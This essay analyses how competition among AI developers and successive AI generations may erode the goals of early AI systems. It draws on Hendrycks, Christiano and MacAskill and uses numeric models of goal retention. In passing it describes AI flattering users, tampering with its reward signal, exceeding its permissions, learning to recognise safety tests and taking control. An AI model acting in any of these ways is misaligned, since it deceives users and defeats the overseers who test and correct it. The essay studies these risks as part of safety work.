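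People then lose control over the next generation too, because AI systems do more of the work of developing it. Hendrycks expects the systems least constrained by their original programmers to improve fastest and drift furthest from what those programmers wanted. He also thinks selection could act very quickly, because several AI generations might eventually fit into a few minutes.

Hendrycks contrasts this with a story in which one company, OpenMind, discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it so cheaply that nobody develops a competing version. Its researchers are trustworthy, and their intentions shape nearly every advanced AI. He considers this highly improbable. He thinks it more likely that some developers will build altruistic systems and other developers' systems will outcompete them.

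Hendrycks calls the traits that competition favors "selfish", but a system can be selfish in this sense without caring about itself. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his argument, defines selfish traits as those that expand AI systems' influence at people's expense. By this definition, an AI behaves selfishly if it helps its developers build a more intelligent system that is harder to understand, even if they asked it to.

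Assadi (2023), in *Will humanity choose its future?*, calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen, as it may have done when farming spread. In a 2023 Hear This Idea interview, *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he explained that he meant what people would choose beforehand. For example, digital workers might come to love working all the time because the ones that loved it got more done, and their approval of the resulting world would not mean that anyone had chosen it.

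Assadi's other examples include minds that lose the capacity for conscious experience because it does not help them do their jobs, and a race to settle space. If whoever settles a region first can keep it, groups that care only about copying themselves may make up a growing share of the settlers at the frontier.

Assadi identifies three conditions that could stop such competition: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defence over attack. He finds it hard to see how people could avoid an evolutionary future without at least one of them. Suppose any one would be enough, and each independently has an even chance of arising. The chance that none arises is then one in eight. For a 99% chance of getting at least one, each would need a chance of about 78%.

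### How fast selection works

Suppose systems with a particular goal end each generation with a fraction *d* fewer resources than if they had grown as fast as their rivals. Their odds, meaning their share of resources divided by their rivals' share, then change as follows:

**odds after *n* generations = starting odds × (1 − *d*)ⁿ**

If the two groups start with equal shares and the first falls behind the second by 5% per generation, the first has about 7% of all resources after 50 generations. If it falls behind by 0.1% per generation, it has about 49%.

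| Cost per generation | Share after 10 generations | Share after 50 | Share after 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 49% | 38% |
| 1% | 47% | 38% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 37% | 7% | almost nothing |
| 10% | 26% | 0.5% | almost nothing |

A larger early share only delays the decline of systems with the costly goal. If they start with 99% of resources and lose 5% per generation relative to their rivals, the two groups are level after about 90 generations. Fifty generations later, the original leaders have 7%, the same share they would have 50 generations after an equal start. In the leverage formula, a high *s* therefore cannot make up for a low *p* in the very long run, unless the leaders use their early dominance to change the rules. A law imposing the same cost on every developer, for example, would reduce *d* to zero.

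The model treats *d* as fixed, but it may depend on how common a goal is. Suppose honest systems can trade with one another without expensive checks. They lose 5% per generation when almost everyone else is dishonest and gain 5% when almost everyone is honest, and the effect changes steadily in between. Honest systems that start with 60% of resources gain 1% in the next generation and eventually take over, while those that start with 40% lose 1% and eventually disappear. The outcome depends on the early shares, even though competition is equally intense in both cases.

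Something similar may explain why animals, despite so much competition, still have many traits that their ancestors had hundreds of millions of years ago. Evolution builds on what already exists, and an animal does best with traits that suit its other traits and the animals around it. AI systems might likewise keep some early goals because later technology and institutions had developed around those goals.

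Hendrycks's argument about options also depends on how others respond. Customers may pay more for a system they can trust with their money, even though a system that can break the law is at least as capable. But if customers can't tell an honest system from a good liar, the liar gets the same business and has the extra options too. Courts and police can also make lawbreaking unprofitable. Crime does not usually take over human societies, even though they contain many criminals, because law-abiding people cooperate against it.

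### Why different goals might compete equally well

Selection may favour certain ways of gaining power without favouring any final goal. Suppose one AI's final goal is to preserve endangered languages and another's is to make as many copies of itself as possible. If both are patient and capable, they may spend the next century building the same power stations and chip factories. The first can start recording languages once its position is secure. Its final goal would then put it at no disadvantage during the competition, and *d* would be zero.

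In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano expressed this idea by comparing people with unaligned AI. He assumed that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use an equivalent one and gain about as much influence. The influence had to be flexible, so that the group could later use it for whatever it decided it wanted.

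The name "strategy-stealing" comes from an argument about games such as noughts and crosses. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move, then follow that strategy as if they were the second player. An extra mark on the board never hurts in this game, so both players would win. That is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

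The comparison with AI is looser, because the competitors may not start with the same opportunities. Two countries with equal wealth might have very different access to the sea, so one could not simply copy the other's navy. But companies already copy a lot from one another. Hendrycks mentions this as part of selection, since developers of weaker systems will copy better designs. If a developer can copy a rival's method for writing better software while keeping its own rules about honesty, the method spreads without the rival's goals.

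Strategy-stealing works best for goals that can be postponed. People need food and housing now, so an AI that cares for them cannot wait a century to provide these. But looking after a fixed population takes a smaller share of resources as the economy grows. Suppose it takes 10% of an AI's resources in the first generation and half the previous percentage in each later one. The ratio of the AI's resources to those of a rival that uses nothing on people would never fall below about 81% of its starting value. If the two began with equal shares, the AI that cares for people would permanently keep about 45% of the total.

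Bostrom's pleasure-loving beings have a harder problem, because they might have to postpone their pleasures indefinitely. If competition never ends, anyone who stops reinvesting to enjoy what they have will lose influence, like the impatient investor in Christiano's earlier model.

### Leaving the competition to machines

Christiano hoped that aligned AI could separate competition from deliberation, by which he meant thinking about what we want, learning from one another and settling disagreements. At present the two affect each other. A politician who spends 20 years trying to win elections may come to believe whatever helps her win. In Christiano's example, Alice and Bob have AI systems that make money, fight wars and keep them safe while they work out what they value. Once they have decided, they tell the systems how to use the influence the systems have gained.

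Alice and Bob could instead agree to stop competing until they had finished thinking, but they would have to halt all fighting and any economic development that might later give one of them an advantage. Having machines compete for them would be less demanding, but it requires AI systems that can win on their owners' behalf and then give the winnings back. If people don't know how to build such systems, the best way to compete may be to empower AI that competes for itself, which will eventually compete with its owners too.

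Even with aligned AI, Christiano did not expect deliberation to be completely separate from competition. Talking to other people is part of thinking well, but every conversation also gives someone a chance to manipulate the others. Bargaining positions can also change while people deliberate. Alice and Bob might promise to treat each other fairly while neither knows who will be more powerful. But if they think slowly while their machines compete quickly, one of them may become far more powerful before they reach an agreement.

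Christiano also worried about losing the discipline of competition. Today, a community that is consistently wrong about the world tends to lose influence to communities that see it more accurately. If machines protected everyone's share, that community could keep enormous resources and use them for projects that nobody really liked. He was comfortable with the idea on balance but did not consider these questions settled.

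### The cost of keeping the same goals

Strategy-stealing assumes that an agent can ensure its successors share its goals with little or no effort. This may be false, because aligning a more capable system is hard. An AI that wants its particular goals to survive has to check each successor carefully, while one that is happy for any successor to have power can skip the checks.

Suppose a reckless AI and a careful AI both double their resources with each new generation. The reckless AI builds a generation every 20 weeks, and the careful AI needs one extra week to check each successor. Over 20 years, the reckless AI doubles its resources 52 times and the careful one between 49 and 50 times. If they started level, the careful AI and its successors would end up with about 15% of the total. If each check took an hour instead of a week, the two would end up with nearly equal shares.

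The reckless AI leaves more successors, but they may not share its original goals. Competition then spreads a willingness to hand power to successors without checking what they value, which could lower the retention rate even if competition did not favour any particular final goal.

History gives some support to this argument. Many empires founded colonies that later broke away, and some spread their parent countries' languages and customs more widely than a cautious policy would have. The countries that try hardest to stop their citizens from changing their minds are also not the most powerful today. People may restrict themselves in similar ways. A devout man who avoids universities because they might weaken his faith gives up knowledge and contacts that could have made him more influential.

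But extreme recklessness is also a disadvantage, because an agent that makes no effort to pass on its nature will have fewer successors like itself, including fewer that share its recklessness. Competition should therefore favour some intermediate level of care. That level is probably lower when there are many unclaimed resources, such as empty star systems or a newly discovered way to design AI, because whoever moves first gains so much. New designs are also harder to check, because experience with the old ones may not apply.

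Technological maturity could reverse this, because AI systems that no longer needed to replace themselves would very rarely have to do the checking. Values could then change quickly during rapid progress and become stable later, so both sides could be right about different periods.

### Where copying a rival's strategy fails

Christiano named several ways people might lose influence even if they could in principle copy an AI's strategy. One is that many people care less about the distant future than an AI might. Suppose people control 90% of all resources but save only a third of theirs for long-term aims, while unaligned AI systems control the other 10% and save everything. The AI systems would then hold a quarter of all resources saved for the future. Christiano thought this would give them a one-time advantage without changing how the competition worked afterwards.

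Wei Dai replied that even a one-time advantage could waste much of the universe's potential value if people would have wanted, after enough thought, to care more about the future. Christiano said he was also worried about people neglecting the long term, especially that they might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. He also thought that plenty of people might not try to align their AI even if researchers knew how, and that whatever values resulted would then gain influence.

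Dai's main objection concerned "corrigible" AI, meaning AI that accepts human correction. Such an AI may follow its user's wishes even when she is mistaken. A rival AI could use a plan too subtle for her to understand, and her own AI might not be able to copy it without doing something she would reject. An AI may be less able to compete the more closely it keeps to what people understand and approve of.

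Christiano answered that he had in mind something closer to "make me money, and then make sure I remain in control of the company" than to narrow instructions such as "start a car company". The user would not need to know which resources mattered, because the AI would know at least as much about that as its rivals. Dai thought Christiano used a broad idea of what people wanted when considering how well the AI could compete, and a narrow one when considering whether it was safe. He also suggested that strategy-stealing was better understood as a goal for researchers to try to achieve than as an assumption they could rely on.

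Some strategies may be impossible to copy for other reasons. In a race to launch space probes, people who want to think carefully before settling the galaxy would have to give up that careful thought to leave as early as their rivals. If a small group can build a weapon that could destroy everything, others cannot protect themselves by matching the group's resources.

### What AI companies' decisions show

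People currently decide which AI systems spread, so a system's success depends partly on what customers will buy, what companies are willing to sell and what governments allow. Company decisions are only indirect evidence about AI goals, because a company can change its policy without changing what its models value, and a model's behavior can change while its final goals stay the same.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests that competition can favour a trait that few people would deliberately choose. In April 2025 the company released an update that made the model flatter its users and support even their bad ideas. OpenAI later said its new training methods had relied more on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had released the update after early trials suggested that users liked it, even though some of its testers had felt that something was slightly wrong.

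OpenAI withdrew the update within days, after widespread criticism. Flattery had helped the model in trials but hurt it once many people were discussing it in public, so even the sign of *d* depended on when the company measured it. But customers' preferences persisted. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that they missed the old model's warmth, and the company brought it back for paying customers. Some may have valued its kindness rather than its flattery, but companies may find it hard to offer one without the other.

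Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 is clearer evidence that competition weakens restraint. The company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that it dropped that pledge. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles Hendrycks's prediction that organisations will loosen constraints when keeping them would let rivals get ahead.

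But the constraint applied to the company rather than to its model, Claude. Anthropic could develop AI faster and still train each version of Claude to be as honest as the last. The change still matters because a faster release can leave less time to find out whether training has worked. It also gives some support to the argument about checking successors, since a company that always waits until it is sure may be overtaken by one that doesn't.

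OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is evidence against the view that competition decides what AI systems value. The company had planned to release the model in October, but in its tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its permissions, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). A simple account of competition would not predict that OpenAI would give up a release in a close race because of how the model behaved.

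However, the company may also have had commercial reasons for this decision, since an AI that exceeds its permissions can damage a customer's business and bring lawsuits or new regulation. The decision therefore does not show that a company would keep a disposition that was good for the world but bad for sales. Also, if developers keep changing a model until it passes their tests, they may get one that has learned to recognise the tests instead of one that respects its limits.

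MacAskill and Davidson pointed out that rival models differ in character. This is further evidence that competition leaves companies some choice. If the market strongly favoured one character, companies that chose another should be losing market share.

They might be losing it slowly. If a character sets its developer back 5% per generation relative to competitors, a developer that started with half the market still has 37% after ten generations. A few years of variety therefore rule out only very strong selection. Current conditions may also be unusually forgiving. Hanson has called the present a "dreamtime", in which economies grow faster than populations and people can keep beliefs and habits that don't help them survive. Someone with a comfortable salary, for example, can be wrong about a distant war for years without going hungry. AI companies with generous investors may have similar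 freedom to choose a character that isn't the most profitable.

Assadi thinks this freedom may not last, because technological progress should slow as people approach the best possible way to do each task, while digital minds will be very easy to copy. If their numbers grew until each could earn only enough to keep running, even a 1% cost might put a system out of business. He considers this speculative and accepts that human populations may not keep growing.

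Companies could measure selection more directly by offering customers two versions of a model that differ in only one disposition and tracking each version's revenue and use. The trial would have to run long enough to catch a reaction like the one to GPT-4o. It could reveal a 5% disadvantage but could easily miss one of 0.1%, which makes almost no difference over ten generations and takes about 700 generations to halve a goal's odds.

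## Comparing the value of work on early goals when the transition is unknown

People who want to shape the first advanced AI systems have to choose what to work on before anyone knows which transition will happen or how well goals survive handovers and competition. MacAskill's 2020 comment implied that their work would matter most if a singleton arrived quickly. Sammy Martin, a researcher who posts online as SDM, replied in the same discussion of Ngo's report that he thought it was unclear which transition would be easier to steer over its whole course, including the period before the first system takes control.

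### Little warning or many chances

Martin accepted that a singleton with the right goals would make everything afterwards easier, because nobody would have to persuade rival companies or governments to cooperate. But a singleton might appear with almost no warning and with effectively random goals. To prevent this, people would have to predict when and where the intelligence explosion would begin and finish the alignment work in time. That might take a lot of coordination beforehand.

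Martin expected that in a gradual transition, developers would face choices between two ways of building AI that were about equally useful at the time but had very different long-term results. His example came from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In what Russell calls the standard model, people give a machine a fixed objective to pursue as well as it can. Russell wants developers to build machines that are uncertain what people want, and so have a reason to ask questions and to let people switch them off. If Russell is right, a few researchers who pushed for this now could improve nearly all later AI systems.

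A standard-model assistant asked for the cheapest flight may book one with a 19-hour layover. The kind of assistant Russell proposes would first ask how much the traveller minds waiting. This difference matters little when the worst result is a wasted day, but much more when the machine runs a country's electricity supply.

Martin's example depends on the two designs being about equally useful in the short term. If customers disliked the questions, and companies that built Russell's machines fell behind their rivals by 5% per generation, those companies' odds would drop by almost four-fifths over 30 generations. The effect of choosing the better design early would then fade.

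Everyone might also choose the wrong design. Martin imagined a scenario in which the accepted standard is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a method Russell helped develop in which a machine learns what a person wants by working with them. As systems become more capable, a deep flaw in the method leads them to tamper with their own reward signal instead of doing their work. The failures build up into a catastrophe over a couple of years. People may see what is going wrong, but nobody has done the research for a different approach, and there is no time left to do it.

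Martin also built a simple model of how much warning people might get. Bostrom's equation for self-improvement has a sudden switch, after which the system can apply all its intelligence to improving itself. In *Modelling Continuous Progress* (2020), Martin instead let the fraction of intelligence it can apply rise smoothly. He then scaled one set of results to today's economy, which doubles in a little over 23 years. With the smooth rise, the economy doubled in nine years, then in four, then in about one. With the sudden switch, it doubled twice at the normal pace and then in about a year. People would therefore see 13 years of obviously unusual growth before the one-year doubling if the rise were smooth, and none if the switch were sudden. Martin called the scaling "irresponsible", and these were only the second settings he had tried, so the model illustrates the difference but doesn't predict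 its size.

### A comparison with invented numbers

The leverage formula, *c × s × p × V*, can show how these considerations trade off. The numbers below are invented, and *V* is the same in every case.

In the fast case, an effort raises by one percentage point the chance that the first system gets the intended goals. That system controls everything, and 80% of the effect lasts. In the gradual cases, more warning makes the same effort five times as effective, but the systems it affects make only a fifth of the world's decisions. Their goals must also last through 30 generations before they stop changing.

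| Transition | *c* | *s* | *p* | Leverage, as a share of *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast singleton | 0.01 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.008 |
| Gradual, 90% retention | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.0004 |
| Gradual, 99% retention | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.0074 |
| Fast singleton after 30 generations, 90% retention | 0.01 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.0003 |

*c × s* is 0.01 in every row, so all the differences come from *p*. Raising the retention rate from 90% to 99% makes the work about 17 times as valuable in a gradual transition. At 99%, the work is worth nearly as much as with a fast singleton. In the last row, a company's systems quickly design 30 generations of successors before one takes control. Work on the first system is worth even less in that case than in the slow transition with the same retention rate.

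With these numbers, the gradual transition matches the fast singleton at a retention rate of about 99.3%. At 90%, better warning could hardly make up the difference, because an effort in the gradual case would have to raise the chance of the intended goals by 94 percentage points to be worth as much as a one-point increase in the fast case.

The figure for the fast singleton may be too high, because nobody knows in advance which company will build it. Suppose five companies are equally likely to build it, and a researcher can work with only one of them. If her work would add one percentage point at the winning company, her one-in-five chance of being there reduces *c* to 0.002 and the total to 0.0016, about a fifth of the value for a gradual transition at 99%. She could avoid this loss by publishing methods that any of the five could use.

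When the transition is unknown, one can multiply the result for each possible transition by that transition's probability and add the products. This table uses the first three rows of the previous one.

| Chance of a fast singleton | Expected leverage at 90% retention | Expected leverage at 99% retention |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0012 | 0.0075 |
| 50% | 0.0042 | 0.0077 |
| 90% | 0.0072 | 0.0079 |

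If the retention rate is 99%, people can disagree completely about which transition is coming and still put almost the same value on the work. If it is 90%, the value rises sixfold as the chance of a singleton goes from 10% to 90%. At that retention rate, the singleton case contributes about two-thirds of the expected value even when its chance is only 10%, and the gradual case contributes more only if that chance is below about 5%.

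MacAskill seems to give more weight to rapid change than he once did. In 2020 he considered the idea of a fast transition highly controversial. In a later comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he wrote that he expected "massive acceleration" from AI systems doing AI research, and that this was the key challenge. But such acceleration would not necessarily produce a singleton.

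Someone unsure of the retention rate should calculate the leverage at each plausible rate and then average the results. If 90% and 99% are equally likely, *p* after 30 generations averages 0.39, which gives a leverage of 0.0039. Using the average rate of 94.5% would give 0.0018, less than half as much. A good measurement of retention might therefore change someone's priorities more than a better forecast of how fast AI will improve.

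### What to work on in each case

For a fast singleton, the obvious priority is the goals of the first system, and only one developer would have to get them right.

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill distinguishes three aims: value-alignment (the AI wants to do good), corrigibility (it accepts people altering it) and control (it cannot do harm even if it tries). He supports all three, but thinks people who care about the quality of the future, as well as human survival, should give more weight to value-alignment. Value-alignment could help even if people lost control. For example, an AI that cared somewhat about humanity might take over without violence and leave people to run a flourishing society on Earth while it used resources outside the solar system.

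MacAskill also thinks it may be easier to give an AI a good way to reason about ethics than the right ethical views. An AI that reasons slightly wrongly may notice and correct the mistake, while one with slightly wrong values will probably try to keep them. But he doubts that companies will build AI that revises its moral views. They want predictable products that avoid controversy, and an AI that acts on its own conclusions might resist correction. This conflict between value-alignment and corrigibility matters most in a fast transition, when there may be no later chance to fix either.

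In a gradual transition, changing one company's first system is less promising than changing a training method that many companies copy. Suppose an effort is only a fifth as likely to change a method used by all five leading companies as it is to change one company's system. The fall in *c* from 0.05 to 0.01 cancels out the rise in *s* from 0.2 to 1, so the comparison depends on which change lasts longer. If there is a 2% chance in each generation that the companies abandon the method, there is a 55% chance that they still use it after 30 generations, whereas only 4% of a change to goals survives that long if 90% is retained in each generation. Changing the method would then be about 13 times as valuable, provided the method did not have a hidden flaw like the one in Martin's story.

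Property rules and treaties could also outlast any particular AI system. MacAskill suggests that new space laws should require international agreement before anyone claims resources beyond the solar system. He thinks such a clause might meet little resistance now, because governments do not expect rapid space settlement and have little at stake. An agreement could also take effect only later, for instance once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's.

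These rules might do little to restrain an existing singleton, since it could repeal them, but they could make one less likely to arise. The Sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so a country with a brief technological lead might use the solar system's resources to outgrow every rival without fighting a war.

It is harder to say what the rules on AI property should be. MacAskill expects some decisions soon, because companies already have legal rights and there may be economic reasons to give AI agents similar ones. If people get used to owning AI systems outright, they may not want to give that up later. But granting AI systems too many rights too early could make it easier for them to take control. He doesn't claim to know the right answer, and he warns that many of the essay's proposals may be misguided or even harmful.

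When nobody knows the right answer, he favours laws that expire unless legislators renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should lapse after 19 years, because the earth belonged to the living. A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones five years later. The temporary nature of the first terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

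A law with a time limit in years could last far too long for AI. If developers released a new generation every two weeks, a 20-year law would last for 520 generations. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after AI systems had done a certain amount of computing.

Making mistakes easier to correct also makes good decisions easier to undo, so it lowers *p* in the leverage formula for whatever goals the first systems have. Someone who is confident about which goals are best might therefore oppose it, but someone who is only 60% confident has more reason to keep the choice reversible. Being able to reconsider is also more valuable if later people will have better judgment. MacAskill suggests developing AI tools for checking facts, forecasting and advising governments, and he thinks donors should be ready to pay AI systems to study the largest strategic questions as soon as the systems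 can do it well.

Temporary rules suit a gradual transition better than a fast takeover, because people have more chances to apply what they have learned. After a fast takeover, a renewal date has no effect unless the singleton is willing to honour it, so developers who expect a singleton would have to build that willingness into the first system.

### Changing which transition happens

People may also be able to influence whether the transition is fast or gradual. How much influence their work on early goals would have is a poor guide, on its own, to which they should prefer, because the transition that gives them more influence could still be worse overall.

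A better comparison uses the chance that each transition goes well. Suppose a fast singleton has a 50% chance of a good outcome and a gradual transition has a 60% chance. Shifting five percentage points of probability from the singleton to the gradual transition then raises the overall chance of a good outcome by half a percentage point. If the difference in value between good and bad outcomes is *V*, this shift is worth 0.005 × *V*, which is similar to the larger figures for work on early goals. If the two chances were swapped, the same shift would lower the expected value by 0.005 × *V*.

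People disagree about whether concentrating power would be good or bad. MacAskill told Wiblin that many people who worry about existential risk want power very concentrated, so that a few actors, or just one, can guide the world through a dangerous period. He doesn't think this view is absurd, but he expects any single actor to have the wrong values even after reflection, and rulers with total power have often been unusually cruel. If governments are going to build superintelligence together, he would prefer a coalition of democracies to the United States alone. If each of five countries had an independent 20% chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance that all five would is about 3 in 10,000. But the chances may not be independent, since the same technology or crisis could threaten democracy in all of them. MacAskill also accepts that a project strong enough to stay ahead of its competitors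 would itself concentrate power.

Slowing the intelligence explosion could give people more time under either arrangement. MacAskill sees two main difficulties. Each country may fear that the other will break an agreement and leap ahead before anyone notices, and laws against improvements in software are hard to enforce. He also sees reasons for hope. Leaders who are already powerful have little to gain from an economy that doubles every six months and might overturn the political order. Spies would probably discover cheating quickly, so each country could respond to the other's actions, which makes cooperation easier than if each had to make a single all-or-nothing choice.

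A country with a large lead could also slow down without falling behind. It could keep people involved in AI research, or choose not to combine its companies' chips. MacAskill estimates that combining them would quickly triple the computing power available for the largest training runs. Outsiders can count new power stations and chip factories more easily than software improvements, so agreements to limit construction might be easier to enforce than agreements to limit software progress.

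In 2026 many people inside the AI industry began to call for something like this. In July, Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported on an open letter signed by staff at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. By September the heads of several leading companies had said they supported slowing down, though they did not agree on how.

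In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a given place build AI above a specified capability level. They suggest that the United States could begin with its own rules and later seek an international agreement. They argue that American rules would also slow China, because the American models that Chinese companies could imitate or steal would be less advanced. They describe their proposals as tentative and say they spent less than a week on them.

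This argument gives a reason to expect American rules to slow progress in China, but it doesn't show that the United States would keep its lead. A Chinese company six months behind could keep copying existing American models until it caught up. Pacing in one country might therefore make a singleton less likely by narrowing the gap between the leading powers, or it might only change which country leads. President Trump has said that only China is happy about a slowdown. China has called the idea a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026). Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, has proposed that the two countries negotiate a freeze on training and releasing new models until both can ensure that AI will stay under human control.

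Smaller companies have a different objection. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, which builds open-source AI, argues that an industry-wide freeze would let whoever had the strongest model dominate the market. He estimates that his institute is about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Alvaro Bedoya, a former Federal Trade Commission member, warns that smaller rivals might have to sell themselves to the leaders or close. Four customers have also sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow down.

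Whether pacing would entrench the leaders depends on the rule. If everyone had to stop all development, Bellamy's institute would stay six months behind. If the rule applied only above a certain level of capability, the institute could close the gap by working up to that level. The leaders might still benefit if only they could afford to comply. A law could also address the complaint that companies were making private agreements. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei proposed one in a second essay, a legal "speed limit" on AI systems building their successors. Anthropic was already running a 14-day version internally.

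How much a slowdown helps also depends on what developers do with the time. If closer inspection of each generation raised the retention rate for good goals from 90% to 95%, the fraction left after 30 generations would rise from 4% to 21%. If developers only released the same systems later, the fraction would still be 4%.
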